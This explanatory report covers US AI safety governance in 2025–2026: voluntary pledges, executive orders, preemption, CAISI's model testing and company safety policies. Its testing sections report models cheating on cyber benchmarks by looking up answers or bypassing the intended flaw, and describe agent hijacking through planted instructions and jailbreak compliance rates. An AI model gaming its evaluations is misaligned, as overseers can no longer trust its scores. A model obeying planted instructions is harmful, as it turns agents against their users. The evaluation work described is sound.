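# Voluntary AI safety pledges, executive action and binding AI rules in the United States, 2025–2026

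## Pledges, executive orders and preemption explained

Between January 2025 and December 2026, the United States government dealt with the dangers of advanced AI mostly without passing laws. The concern was frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers promised to test these models for dangerous abilities, the Commerce Department examined some of them under voluntary agreements with the developers, and President Trump issued executive orders. Congress passed no general AI safety statute. Several states wrote their own AI laws, and the White House tried to stop them.

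A pledge, an executive order and a law can describe the same safety test in nearly the same words, but they differ in what happens when a company skips the test or a new President takes office.

### Who can enforce it and who can undo it

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can enforce it | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the President, or a state legislature and governor | Agencies and courts; private parties too, if the statute lets them sue | The legislature, with another statute; a court, if the statute is unconstitutional |
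| Agency rule | A federal agency, using power that a statute gives it | The agency and the courts | The agency, with a new rule; Congress; a court, if the rule exceeds the statute |
| Executive order | The President | The President, over federal agencies; over companies only where the Constitution or a statute supplies the power | The same President or a later one; a court; Congress, where the order rests on power that Congress delegated |
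| Voluntary pledge | A company | Nobody | The company |

A statute lasts because replacing it takes another statute. Agency rules, also called regulations, bind companies in much the same way, but an agency can regulate only within the power that Congress gave it. Judges now enforce that limit more closely. They used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a doctrine called Chevron deference. The Supreme Court has overturned that doctrine, and judges no longer defer to agencies on what their statutes mean, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. An agency that wants to extend an old communications or consumer protection statute to AI has to convince a court that its reading is correct.

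Executive orders are easier to misread because they look like laws. An executive order is a written instruction from the President to federal agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a primer from the Congressional Research Service (the research arm of Congress), explains that an order has legal force only if it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the President. The classic case dates from 1952, when President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike from halting production during the Korean War. The Supreme Court struck down the order because neither a statute nor the Constitution allowed it. Courts still use the scale from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, under which a President's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent,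 and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants.

For example, presidents have weak authority over federal spending when they act by executive order. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled against an order in which Trump had told agencies to withhold grants from cities with "sanctuary" immigration policies. The judges reasoned that Congress controls spending and had not let the President add that condition. A similar question arose in December 2025, when Trump tried to use broadband grants to pressure states over their AI laws.

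The strongest executive orders rest on a statute such as the Defense Production Act and can reach private companies. That act lets the President give defense contracts priority and allocate materials. Trump invoked it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic.

A later president can still easily undo an executive order. In 1992 the first President Bush ordered most federal contractors to post a notice telling workers they need not join a union. Clinton revoked the order in 1993, the second President Bush reinstated the requirement in 2001, and Obama revoked it again in 2009.

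A voluntary pledge is a public promise that a company makes without a statute requiring it, and the pledge sets no penalty for breach. A company that deceives its customers may be sued under ordinary consumer protection law, but the suit would be for the deception, not the broken pledge, and the company can usually avoid deceiving them by announcing that the promise has changed. Company safety policies are also voluntary pledges unless a law requires them. A safety policy is a published document, which the developer can rewrite, listing the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

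### Preempt and forestall

Under the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, valid federal law displaces state law on the same matter, which lawyers call preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) sorts the court cases by how Congress showed its intent to displace state law.

Preemption is express when Congress writes the displacement of state law into the statute. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it barred states from enforcing any law related to airline prices, routes or services. The Supreme Court later relied on that clause to stop a state from policing how airlines advertised their fares.

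Field preemption needs no such clause. Courts can infer that Congress left the states no room to regulate when federal regulation is thorough enough or the federal interest dominant enough. In 1941, the Supreme Court held that a Pennsylvania law requiring foreign residents to register with the state and carry an identification card had to yield to Congress's own registration scheme. When federal law occupies a field, it displaces even state laws that support the federal aim.

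Conflict preemption applies when a particular state requirement clashes with a federal one. In the Supreme Court's hypothetical example, federal law forbids the sale of avocados with more than 7 percent oil, and state law forbids the sale of those with less than 8 percent. No seller could obey both, so the state law would give way. Courts also find a conflict where a state law obstructs a federal purpose. In 2000 the Court blocked a state negligence claim against Honda over a car without a driver's airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately left carmakers a choice of restraints.

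An agency rule can preempt state law just as a statute can. In the Honda case, the Department of Transportation had written the preempting standard. Steptoe's *Executive Order on AI*, a law firm's note on the December 2025 order against state AI laws, is therefore slightly too narrow in saying that only Congress can preempt state law. ZwillGen, another law firm, says that valid federal regulations can too. Both firms agree that an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, which is the most important point for 2025 and 2026.

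There was also little federal AI law for state laws to conflict with. Courts decide preemption cases by looking to Congress's purpose. They sometimes, though inconsistently, presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over matters such as health and safety unless it made that clear. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* reported in June 2025 that Congress had enacted no statute establishing broad authority to regulate AI. By December 2026 it still had not, so a court would have had little legislation from which to infer Congress's purpose on AI safety.

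To forestall a law is to keep it from being written, or to cause it to be written in a weaker form. Legislators may conclude that companies are already doing the work, or that a bill is not worth a federal lawsuit and the loss of federal money. Unlike preemption, this involves no judge and invalidates no state law. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Tries to Thwart "Onerous" AI State Regulation* (2025), another law firm's note, uses "forestall" in this sense for an order that works through threats of lawsuits and withheld funds.

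Preemption means displacing state law through valid federal law, while forestalling a law means making it less likely or weaker. A voluntary pledge cannot preempt state law, and whether it forestalls later legislation depends on the evidence in each case. A pledge can also have the opposite effect, because it may give legislators a list of duties that companies have already publicly accepted, making a bill easier to draft and harder for those companies to oppose.

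### Why governments single out cyber, biological and chemical misuse

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined the models of most concern by the serious risks they could pose. Its examples were models that substantially help non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, models that automate the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and models that evade human control through deception.

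Cyber misuse means using a model to find weaknesses in software and break in through them. Hospitals, banks and power grids all run on software, and an attacker who has automated a method can repeat it with little effort, even from another country. Defenders need the same skill because they have to find a flaw before they can fix it, so a government cannot simply ask for models that lack it.

Few people have the training to make a biological weapon, and officials fear that an AI model could supply part of the expertise that others lack. An infectious agent can also spread far beyond the place where someone releases it, so a single successful attack could be catastrophic. Biden's order reflected this concern by setting the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data at a thousandth of the computing power that applied to other models.

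Chemical weapons raise the same worry about expertise. Chemicals do not reproduce, so the harm from one release is more contained, but a release can still kill large numbers of people at once.

This short list probably appeals partly for practical reasons. Governments already have security agencies that know these threats, and testers can check a model for the relevant abilities before it goes on sale. Discrimination and job losses are harder to test for in advance and more politically contested.

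### The position before 2025

On July 21, 2023, the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from the privacy group EPIC, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out their eight pledges. The first was to have internal and external "red teams", people who attack a system to find its faults, test major new models. These tests were to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, the control of physical systems, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias. The companies also promised to work toward sharing information about dangers with one another and governments, to guard unreleased model weights (the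 numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The remaining pledges covered ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, public reports on what new models can and cannot do, research on societal risks, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The scope clause narrowed some of these pledges. Those that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful overall than any then released, which excluded every product already on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The testing pledge applied to "major public releases", so it did not cover a model that a company kept for its own use. Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that the commitments did not settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

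Eight more companies joined on September 12, 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The text they signed, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), is close to the July one but differs in scope. It covers models more powerful than the company's own current best, regardless of what the rest of the industry has. Under the July wording, a company some way behind the leaders might never have released a model that was covered. The September text was more lenient in one respect, since signatories had to attend to each listed risk only where it was relevant to a model's capabilities and use.

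The White House presented these pledges as a step toward law rather than a substitute for it. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden called the pledges a promising step and said that managing the risk would take new laws and regulations. That September, his administration described them as a "bridge to government action".

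Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Much of it told agencies to write guidelines, build testing facilities and study risks. But in Section 4.2, Biden invoked the Defense Production Act and directed the Secretary of Commerce to require regular reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, potential "dual-use foundation models". Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests. Until the Secretary set other criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for a model trained primarily on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days to perform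 10²⁶ operations.

Section 4.2 required a company to report its test results, even alarming ones, but did not stop it from releasing the model. A company could also have challenged the requirement in court, because the Defense Production Act powers that Richards describes concern contracts and materials, and may not have covered reports on the training of software. The requirement ended when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

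In August 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute reached testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic through separate memoranda of understanding, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, an announcement from the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, was to receive major new models before and after their public release. Its staff would study how to measure the models' capabilities and risks, and planned to suggest safety improvements to the developers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding, so the institute could not use them to compel access or make either company follow its advice.

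Of these arrangements, only the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 bound AI companies. The 2023 commitments and the 2024 memoranda did not.

In 2025, AI companies' safety commitments were mostly agreements between single companies and the government, plus the safety policies that each company wrote for itself. The phrase "the 2025 commitments" can mislead, because it suggests that the companies signed something together that year. No joint safety pledge to the federal government stands out from 2025, and there may have been none. Six companies signed the best-known joint accord, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026.

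## Federal safety testing becomes voluntary in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation was part of the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled 78 earlier orders and memoranda. In the opening section, Trump attacked diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" but did not mention AI.

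### The duties that lapsed

The revocation ended AI developers' duty to report to the Commerce Department under Section 4.2 of Biden's order. Commerce had already required such reporting once, on January 26, 2024, when its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as building or planning potential dual-use foundation models.

The bureau then proposed a rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, to make the reports regular. A company would notify the bureau every quarter if it was training a model above the order's general computing threshold or planned to within six months. It would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm this for seven more quarters. The bureau thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters,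 and that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the model threshold.

The bureau also made a fuller legal argument than Biden's order had. One section of the Defense Production Act lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. The bureau reasoned that military suppliers would be building AI models into aircraft and security software, so the government needed to know whether those models were reliable and hard to attack. That section supports the reporting duty better than the act's better-known powers over contracts and materials would. The duty apparently ended before any court had ruled on whether the act authorized it.

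The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a Georgetown University database of AI laws and policies. The order it was based on was revoked two months later.

Cloud companies also avoided a possible reporting requirement. Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) had directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring them to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. That instruction was based on a national emergency over foreign hacking, declared in 2015. Trump confirmed in a March 2025 letter to Congress that the emergency was still in effect.

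The revocation did not by itself cancel the 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which were separate documents.

On January 23 Trump signed a second order, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). Its first section announced the revocation of "certain existing AI policies", though Trump had already revoked Biden's order three days earlier. The new order set a policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with this policy. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and three presidential advisers had 180 days to write an action plan. None of these instructions applied to AI companies, and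 the word "safe" appears only in the title of Biden's order.

### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

Trump's January orders did not mention the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department office that had signed the 2024 agreements. On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, still inside NIST (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

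Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. In the next sentence, he promised that their systems would remain secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025), a commentator at Harvard's Kennedy School, called the language "somewhat contradictory" the following day.

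The list of tasks below Lutnick's remarks is more precise. CAISI is to reach voluntary agreements with companies that develop or evaluate AI, and to lead "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that could threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

Lutnick did not define "demonstrable". The term most naturally means a danger that a tester can show in an existing model, for instance by having it break into a practice server, rather than one forecast for models nobody has built. On that reading, the testing program would exclude bias and other social harms, and loss of human control, which Biden's order had named, would be harder to include unless someone could produce it in a test. But "such as" leaves the list open, so CAISI could add to it without asking Congress or rewriting its remit. The word "unclassified" leaves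 classified work to the defense and intelligence agencies CAISI coordinates with.

Much of the old institute survived. In MacKenzie's notice *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. The group had some grounds for this, since the institute had set up a taskforce under Biden with experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, so that people who knew about weapons could help test models. CAISI kept the taskforce, which included more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

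CAISI's duties besides testing changed more. Lutnick made it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. He also told it to compare American AI with that of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign systems, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". CAISI therefore both looks for faults in American models and promotes American technology abroad, which gives it some reason to publicize faults in foreign models more readily than faults in American ones.

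### The AI Action Plan

The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had ordered in January, on July 23. It followed more than 10,000 public comments, according to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*. The plan contains recommendations for federal agencies to carry out. Georgetown's AGORA database, in its entry *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), classes it as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector. The plan created no legal duty for AI developers.

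Most of the plan is about building faster. Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) described it as permission for industry to move as fast as it wants. Near the end, though, the White House warned that the most powerful models might soon pose new national security risks from cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It reasoned that because American models led the world, their dangers were likely to be a preview of what adversaries would soon have. The White House told CAISI to evaluate frontier models for these risks in partnership with the companies that build them, and to involve agencies with expertise in the weapons.

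The plan is stricter about biology laboratories than about AI developers. Biden had wanted recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed a screening framework, and had suggested that a supplier's attestation could be enough proof. The plan recommends that every institution with federal research funding use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and that this be enforced rather than left to voluntary attestation. The administration was willing to impose a safety condition where it controlled the funding and could identify the dangerous product, but it proposed nothing comparable for developers of AI models that might help someone design dangerous DNA.

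Under the plan, NIST and CAISI were to write guidelines for agencies to use in testing AI systems, both for their own purposes and for compliance with existing law. CAISI was to bring federal testers and researchers together at least twice a year. Regulators were to explore using evaluations when applying existing law to AI, which was the closest the plan came to binding tests. The White House also conceded that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and proposed a research program, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, to understand and control them.

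Federal purchasing gave the government another way to influence developers. The plan called for agencies to buy large language models only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias", but did not add a test for dangerous capabilities to that condition. It also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that use AI. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from the Georgetown research center CSET, noted that the framework did not specifically mention misinformation.

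The passage on state AI laws had the longest-lasting political influence. The White House wrote that federal money for AI should not go to states whose "burdensome AI regulations" would waste it, but that Washington should leave states free to pass prudent laws that were not "unduly restrictive to innovation". The instruction to the Office of Management and Budget was narrower. It was to help agencies with discretionary AI-related programs consider a state's "AI regulatory climate", consistent with applicable law, and limit funding where the state's rules might make that funding less effective. The Federal Communications Commission was to examine whether state AI rules interfered with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934.

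The July 2025 plan did not define "burdensome", so a state legislator could not tell whether a bill requiring safety reports from large developers would put any grant at risk. Congress had just dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI rules, and CSET considered it unclear whether an executive-branch effort would meet the same resistance. In December, Trump returned to the idea of tying funding to state AI rules in a much more specific order.

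### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI can download and test a model without permission if the developer has published its weights. For closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, it needs the company's cooperation. An ordinary customer account is not enough, because the commercial versions have filters that block dangerous requests. In a 2026 evaluation with Britain's AI Security Institute, CAISI tested closed American models with these system-level safeguards switched off to measure the models' full capabilities. Switching them off would be hard to arrange without the developer.

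The testers then give the model tools and a limit on tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. In cyber tests the model usually works as an agent, so it can run a command, look at the result and try something else. When CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in 2026, it allowed 500,000 or a million tokens (by a weighted count) per test, depending on the test set. It first reproduced the developer's published score on a science exam to check that it had set the model up correctly.

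The tasks depend on the risk being tested, and in a November 2025 post CAISI described several that it uses for cyber and software skills. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the model must exploit a vulnerable system or search through files to find a secret string. CVE-Bench tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in real software into a working attack, and CAISI keeps a private version with some additional tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, the model repairs real faults in open-source programs. Repairing software is a widely useful skill, but a model that has it also tends to be good at analyzing code it might attack.

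Biology and chemistry capabilities are harder to test directly, because nobody can responsibly ask a model to make a pathogen to see whether it works. Testers generally use expert exam questions, laboratory troubleshooting problems, or experiments in which novices try a harmless procedure with a model's help. High scores on written questions show that the model has relevant knowledge, but not whether an untrained person could use that knowledge.

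Software grades most of the answers and can be fooled. CAISI searched its records and found that some models had looked up a published solution online. Others had taken a target server offline without using the flaw they were supposed to exploit. Successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its test sets, but failed attempts were much more common.

A score is hard to interpret alone, so CAISI runs the same tasks on reference models, usually well-known American ones. Its later reports combine many cyber tasks into one estimate using a method inspired by item response theory, a branch of exam statistics that accounts for differences in question difficulty. CAISI words its conclusions cautiously. In its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, it judged the model "probably more robust" than other open-weight models against one type of attack and gave the measurements below that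 judgment.

For an American model that is not yet on sale, the developer receives the test results and any suggested fixes, then decides what to do. Outsiders usually learn of the findings only if CAISI or the company publishes them.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, releases the weights of its models, so CAISI could test them without the company's help. CAISI published the results on September 30, 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other agencies.

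The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. When CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it published cyber scores for most of the same models:

| Model | CVE-Bench, % solved | Cybench, % solved |
|---|---|---|
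| OpenAI GPT-5 | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Opus 4 | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7 | 16.7 |

Lutnick announced that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". On CVE-Bench, that is fair when its models are compared with GPT-5 and Opus 4, but much less so when they are compared with gpt-oss, which anyone can download, like DeepSeek's models. On Cybench, the gap depends heavily on the American model. GPT-5 scored 33.5 points higher than V3.1, but Opus 4 scored only 6.9 points higher, a difference of about three of the 40 puzzles. Cheating that CAISI found in its records may also have raised the American scores a little. The models it caught looking up Cybench answers or bypassing the intended flaw on CVE-Bench all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, although it is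 not clear that those runs counted toward these scores.

The security tests showed starker differences. CAISI tested "agent hijacking", in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow the planted instructions. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. When CAISI used a common "jailbreak", wording meant to get past a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models.

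The two sets of results concern different risks. A model with weak hacking skills is less useful to an attacker, so DeepSeek's low cyber scores are mildly reassuring about the first risk in CAISI's remit. Its readiness to comply is alarming mainly if it can give dangerous help. The hijacking result concerns the business or person who installs a DeepSeek agent, which an attacker could turn against them. The main findings include no result on biological or chemical weapons, two of the three risks Lutnick named in June.

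The other findings were more about trade competition. One American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones, a comparison the Action Plan had asked for. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January. Lutnick concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation shows that CAISI could run a detailed comparison and publish figures that others could dispute. It is poor evidence of how CAISI would handle a worrying result from an American company, because DeepSeek had no agreement to withdraw from and no part in the administration's plans.

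### The case for voluntary testing and its limits

The administration first argued that the United States had to move quickly. In the Action Plan, the White House said the country had to win the AI race as it had won the space race, because "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain the economic and military benefits. According to the plan, delay at home would hand those benefits to China, and AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", whether state or federal. The plan also quoted Vice President JD Vance, who had told a summit in Paris that onerous regulation would paralyze the technology and unfairly favor established companies. According to GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser and one of the plan's three signatories, had made a similar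 case at his confirmation hearings in February, when he called for rules that would let American AI companies grow and their products become the world's default.

The argument about expertise is less explicit, but it underlies CAISI's design. Developers know their models best, and only they have the unreleased versions. Testers who come as partners may get engineers' time, early versions and frank answers, while a company facing a regulator might send its lawyers and disclose only what the law requires. In return, the government can offer its weapons specialists' knowledge of biological and chemical threats, which a software company cannot easily acquire. Two of the leading developers had signed up in 2024, though no statute required it.

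Speed is a weaker reason for dropping the reporting duty in particular. The Bureau of Industry and Security had estimated that its quarterly reports would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies newly covered, roughly the work of two and a half full-time employees. That would not have slowed OpenAI or Google noticeably. The White House's stronger complaint was that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This is an objection to what the reports might lead to, and Biden had said that he wanted legislation to follow. But the White House could have kept the reports and opposed the legislation.

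Critics of the voluntary approach can point out that CAISI's remit gives it no power to demand a model, insist on a version without safeguards, or make a company wait for the results. Companies that expect a test to go badly have the strongest reason to refuse it. Even a willing developer may allow only a few days for testing if a rival is about to release a competing product. If CAISI finds something dangerous, the most it can do under a voluntary agreement is tell the developer and other parts of the government.

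Officials could not stop a release under Biden's order either, but they would have known about an alarming result. After January 2025, the government relied on companies to volunteer such information before a release.

Other agencies have powers that CAISI lacks. According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute, the Commerce Department removed public access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 by putting export controls on them. Its authority came from export law, not from any testing agreement. Some Republicans wanted to regulate models more directly. When Trump set up a voluntary review of certain models that same month, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri supported it as a safety measure but told Roll Call that he "would go farther" by enacting a bill he had written with Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat (*Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced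 AI*, 2026).

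## What companies pledged in 2025 and how far they kept it

After the federal reporting duty lapsed, the most detailed safety promises left in the United States were those AI companies had written for themselves. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies, and four more joined them later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published policy by December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty had not published one as agreed.

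### The policies in force in 2025

The policies share a basic design, in which a model gets extra protection once it crosses a set threshold of dangerous ability. Some protections stop customers from getting dangerous help. Others stop thieves from copying the model's weights, because anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

In late 2025 Anthropic was working under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The other four policies were OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025).

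Anthropic restated its weapons threshold in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Its position on cyberattacks was looser, since strong cyber skills only "may" require more than its baseline protections, according to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), a comparison of the policies.

| Company | Risk | Capability that triggers action | What the company then promises |
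|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Biological, chemical | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training obtain, make or use such weapons | Stronger defenses against misuse and against theft of the weights, known as ASL-3 |
| Anthropic | Cyber | No fixed trigger | Stronger protections "may" apply |
| OpenAI | Biological, chemical | High: gives a novice meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in making a known threat. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or can complete the whole process through lab equipment without human help | High: safeguards before release and tighter security. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
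| OpenAI | Cyber | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: does this with unknown flaws in many well-defended vital systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | As above, plus safeguards against misbehavior by the model before large-scale use inside OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | Biological, chemical | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | Before outside release, an internal review of a "safety case", a written argument that the risk is acceptable; a recommended level of security for the weights |
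| Google DeepMind | Cyber | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | The same |
| Meta | Biological, chemical | High: significantly helps with a scenario such as a small, low-skilled group carrying out complex weapons work. Critical: the scenario would not happen without the model | High: no release until Meta has reduced the risk. Critical: stop development if Meta cannot reduce it |
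| Meta | Cyber | The same two levels, for scenarios such as a fully automated break-in to a well-protected company network | The same |
| xAI | Biological, chemical | A user's request touches one of five steps toward a weapon, such as acquiring a pathogen | Filters block the answer; xAI deploys a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted test questions |
| xAI | Cyber | None; outside tests put the models below a human professional | Models refuse requests that show clear criminal intent |

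None of the five set a separate threshold for chemical weapons, and most of the detail is about biology. OpenAI planned to prioritize biological tests and apply the results to the whole biological and chemical category, because it expected biological attacks to be worse. Anthropic's first ASL-3 filters covered only biological weapons. A model with unusual skill in chemistry but ordinary skill in biology might therefore have gone on sale at either company with little extra protection.

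The companies also planned for disasters of different sizes. OpenAI's plan covered events that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold was much lower, at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion. But xAI's 1-in-20 limit applies to how often a model answers forbidden questions, so it mostly tests the filters and is a poor guide to what the model could do for someone who got past them. xAI also ran public tests of dangerous knowledge but set no limit on any of the scores.

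Meta's top threshold is hard to reach. A model counts as critical only if an attack scenario "would not occur without this particular model", so an equally capable rival product might keep Meta's model below the threshold. If a model did cross it, Meta would pause development and look for other obstacles to the disaster. If it found one, it could add that obstacle to the policy as a new scenario and move the model down to the High category, where development can continue.

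OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's pledges allowed them to relax their safeguards if a competitor's were weaker. OpenAI could lower its requirements after confirming that another developer had released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind could cite a competitor's weaker safeguards as a reason why its own release added little danger. This reasoning makes sense for any single release, since an attacker will use whichever model is easiest to misuse. But if every company follows it, the least careful developer strongly influences everyone's standards.

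The companies made all these judgments internally. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI promised to publish its test results and its reasons for each major release, with redactions. Google DeepMind promised less, saying it would "aim to" tell governments if a model had crossed a threshold and posed a serious, unaddressed risk.

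### Claude Opus 4 and the biological threshold

Anthropic had to apply its policy to an unclear case in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its earlier models had all run under the baseline standard, ASL-2. That standard involved training models to refuse dangerous weapons requests and guarding their weights against opportunistic theft, according to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*. A model had to move up to ASL-3 if it crossed the threshold or if Anthropic could not yet show that it was far enough below it.

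The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the capability threshold not to need ASL-3 protections, but it had improved on tasks that stand in for biological weapons work. Anthropic expected the next models to come close to the threshold and began preparing the protections before it knew whether it would need them. Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including on tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic was still working out whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold when it released the model, and it turned on the ASL-3 protections because it could not rule that out. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less and stayed well below the threshold.

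Biosecurity specialists had told Anthropic that making such a weapon takes a long time and involves steps that often fail, so an attacker would need a model's help repeatedly. The company therefore concentrated on preventing "universal jailbreaks", which work reliably. It did not try to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin.

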